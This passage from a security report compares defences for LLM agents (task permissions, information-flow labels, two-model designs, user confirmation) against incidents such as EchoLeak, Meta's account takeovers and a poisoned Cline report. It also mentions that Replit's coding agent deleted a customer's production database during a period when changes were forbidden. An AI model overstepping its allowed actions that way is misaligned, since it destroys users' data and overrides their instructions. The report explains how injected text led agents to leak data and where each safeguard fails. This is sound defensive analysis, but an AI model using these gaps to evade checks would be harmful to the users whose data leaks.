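| Instructions or labels that the model should respect | 26 of 198 (13.1%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
| Limits on tools, such as lists of allowed actions and narrow credentials | 26 of 730 (3.6%) | 98 of 352 (27.8%) |
| Tracking where data came from, alone or in combination | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (4.8%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

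The rows cover different incidents, so they don't rank the defences fairly. But the second row shows a weakness in tool limits. Many of them matched the form of an action and failed when the same action took another form. The permissions in the table of attacks therefore need to describe what an agent may access or change, not just which commands look acceptable.

### EchoLeak and the displayed answer

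FIDES in its usual form would have missed EchoLeak, which leaked data through the displayed answer. Costa and colleagues treat a reply to the user as inconsequential and check policies only before tool calls. They mention that checking every action the agent proposes, including its final reply, would close this gap.

The check must also use the right list of readers. Suppose that an internal document's permitted readers are {employee, colleague} and the attacker's email has the readers {employee, outsider}. Only the employee may read an answer that draws on both, so $S = \{\text{employee}\}$. The permitted-readers policy allows the answer if everyone who can read the channel is in that set:

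$$R \subseteq S.$$

If the developer assumes that only the employee sees the chat window, then $R = \{\text{employee}\}$ and the answer passes. But software that loads an image sends the image's address to an outside server, so the real set of readers is $R = \{\text{employee}, \text{outsider}\}$. With that set, the policy blocks the answer.

Alternatively, the developer could make their assumption true by displaying the answer in a form that can't contact an outside server. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues require something similar for all six of their patterns, because an embedded link can leak data even when the agent has no harmful tools. Microsoft had tried to restrict links and images, but EchoLeak got past both safeguards. Plain text would be more reliable, though employees would lose useful links.

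The trusted-context policy is a poor fit for answers. If it applied to them, Copilot couldn't answer any question after reading an outside email.

Separating the models doesn't stop data from leaking this way either. The planning model would never see the attacker's email, but a quarantined model would read it alongside the internal documents and write the answer. Giving each document its own quarantined model, as in the map-reduce pattern, would help because the model reading the hostile email would have no secrets to leak. But it would then be hard for Copilot to compare an outside email with an internal report, which employees would want it to do.

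Reddy and Gujral conclude that no single measure is enough against EchoLeak. They recommend combining access controls based on where data came from with output checks and strict browser rules. Evidence from other attacks supports their attention to outputs. Eleven of Wang and colleagues' tests caused no harm at first because the original report left out a detail of the product, such as whether its interface displays images. Eight reproduced the harm once the researchers supplied the detail.

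### Meta's assistant and the caller's rights

A two-model version of Meta's assistant would still have given the account to the wrong person, because it would have treated the stranger as its user. The planning model would have read the stranger's request to send a reset link to a certain address and written a short plan to do so. No untrusted document would have influenced that plan, and the agent would have followed it exactly.

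FIDES would have had the same problem, because its threat model treats user messages as trusted. A developer could change that and label a reset link as readable only by the account's owner. The label could require a check before the link is sent, but the software would still have to determine whether the address belonged to the owner, which is the comparison Meta's code failed to make.

The action-selector pattern comes closer, if the developer chooses the actions carefully. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a customer service chatbot can only direct people to the settings page to change their own password. That wouldn't help somebody who can't log in. An action that sends a link only to the registered address would help most of those people and would have prevented these takeovers. The flaw would have remained if the action accepted any address, however few actions were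 allowed.

This protection comes from the limits on what the action is allowed to do, so it belongs in the permissions column. It also doesn't depend on the model, which couldn't send the link anywhere else even if it completely misinterpreted the caller.

### Coding agents that need a stranger's text

Coding agents account for 67 of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues considered suitable for rebuilding, more than any other kind of agent. The largest group was prompt injection against coding agents, with 27 incidents.

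Cline's agent sorted problem reports, a job that suits a two-model design because the only output it needs is a category. A quarantined model could read each report and choose the category from a fixed list. An attacker could then get a report put in the wrong category, but could do little else.

An agent needs to know what bug reports say to fix the bugs, which is why the strict two-model agent in Hu and colleagues' test fixed none. FIDES's trusted-context policy would cause a similar problem, because it blocks any consequential command once the agent has read a report. If the policy makes an exception for editing code, a stranger's text can influence the code.

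Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem for defences that control actions. Nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an agent can do securely. The usual answer is to ask the user to approve the action, but an attacker can try to mislead the user too.

Permissions still greatly affect how much damage an attack can do. The agent could edit a separate copy of the code, run tests without network access and propose a draft change. If it has no publishing credential and can't approve its own draft, an attacker can use hostile text to corrupt the draft but not to release it to customers. If Cline's agent had worked under these limits, nobody could have used the January report to publish the February version. A person would still have to find any fault in the draft, and a fault that looks like an ordinary bug is easy to miss.

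### What all three designs leave open

None of the designs can determine whether a plausible statement is true. In most cases the table marks as stopped, the outsider could still put false information into a summary, a draft or a reply. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their goals. FIDES's stricter policy, which accepts only trusted arguments, would prevent an agent from sending any summary of outside emails, whether distorted or accurate.

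An agent can also misuse an action that its task permits. Capping the number of actions doesn't always prevent this, because the order of the steps matters too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* examines an agent that may send one message in each run. If the agent reads an outsider's email before sending its planned reply, an injected instruction can make it use that one message to send out private data. If it sends the planned reply first, the attacker has no message left to use.

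Harmful use of a permitted action often involves no attacker. Of the 72 incidents in Wang and colleagues' collection that caused harm in practice, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injection. In one of the incidents without an attacker, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database during a period when the customer had forbidden changes. Integrity labels and separate models do little in such a case, because no outsider's text misled the agent. A permission that excluded the production database would have prevented the loss.

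Information-flow control is only as accurate as its labels. The verdict in the table depends on finer labels than Microsoft's experimental ones for GitHub, which mark everything in a private repository as private and trusted. If Azure DevOps used the same scheme, a colleague's pull request would count as trusted, and a single "private" label wouldn't distinguish one project from another. Both of FIDES's policies would then have allowed the agent to post the other project's wiki.

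FIDES treats tool descriptions as trusted, and that label can also be wrong. Malicious or altered components caused more harm than any other root cause for all five models that Wang and colleagues tested, with rates between 49% and 73%. In one test, a tool changed after the user had approved it. The agent caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval applied to the tool's name, but in none when it applied to a digest of the tool's description, which the software checked at every call.

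Finally, a policy can permit too much even when the software enforces it perfectly. People often approve tools one at a time, which can hide the danger of combining them. Dongol shows that an agent with only a mailbox or only a web-fetching tool can be secure, but an agent with both leaks private data. A developer who adds a tool therefore has to reconsider the whole set.

### Combinations that cover each other's gaps

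Task permissions and information-flow control work well together because they fail for different reasons. Permissions would have stopped the Meta takeovers, which information-flow labels would have missed. Labels would have stopped ShadowLeak, where permissions had to allow access to both the mailbox and the web because the task needed them. Permissions also limit the harm from a missing label, since an agent that can't open the customer database can't leak records that somebody forgot to label. Labels protect the data that the agent does need to read.

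Labels can also make up for much of what a two-model design lacks. Without them, the quarantined model can copy private notes into a message that was already in the plan. In Dongol's model, a monitor prevents this by blocking any outgoing message that contains private data. This works however the quarantined model behaves, provided the attacker can't see blocked requests, but it also blocks legitimate replies that contain private data.

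This combination still leaks if private data determines which of two harmless messages the agent sends. CaMeL's strict mode is meant to close that gap by tagging a value with the data that affected the decision to use it, as well as the data the value came from. Strict mode would probably block more legitimate work, and Dongol has not yet tested it in the model.

Confirmation helps in the remaining cases, such as a payment to an account number found in a bill. In Wang and colleagues' tests it prevented all harm, but the simulated user approved only actions requested in the task. Real users approve many harmful requests, so a product should require confirmation only for the few actions that permissions and labels can't settle. Confirmation can also leave work unfinished. With it, GPT-5.6-luna completed only 7 of 27 tasks, although the other four models each completed at least 17.

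These combinations are harder to add to an existing product. According to Narisetty and colleagues, a developer can put Progent's checks in front of an unmodified agent, but has to adopt a new planner for FIDES and rewrite the agent for CaMeL. They suggest giving a monitor like Progent information about where data came from. But such a monitor has access only to what goes into the agent's tools and what comes out. If the model rewords a stranger's email and uses the result in a later call, the monitor can't trace which words came from the stranger. It would have to treat everything afterwards as influenced by the email, as FIDES does with anything its model has read, and would block much of the same legitimate work that FIDES blocks.
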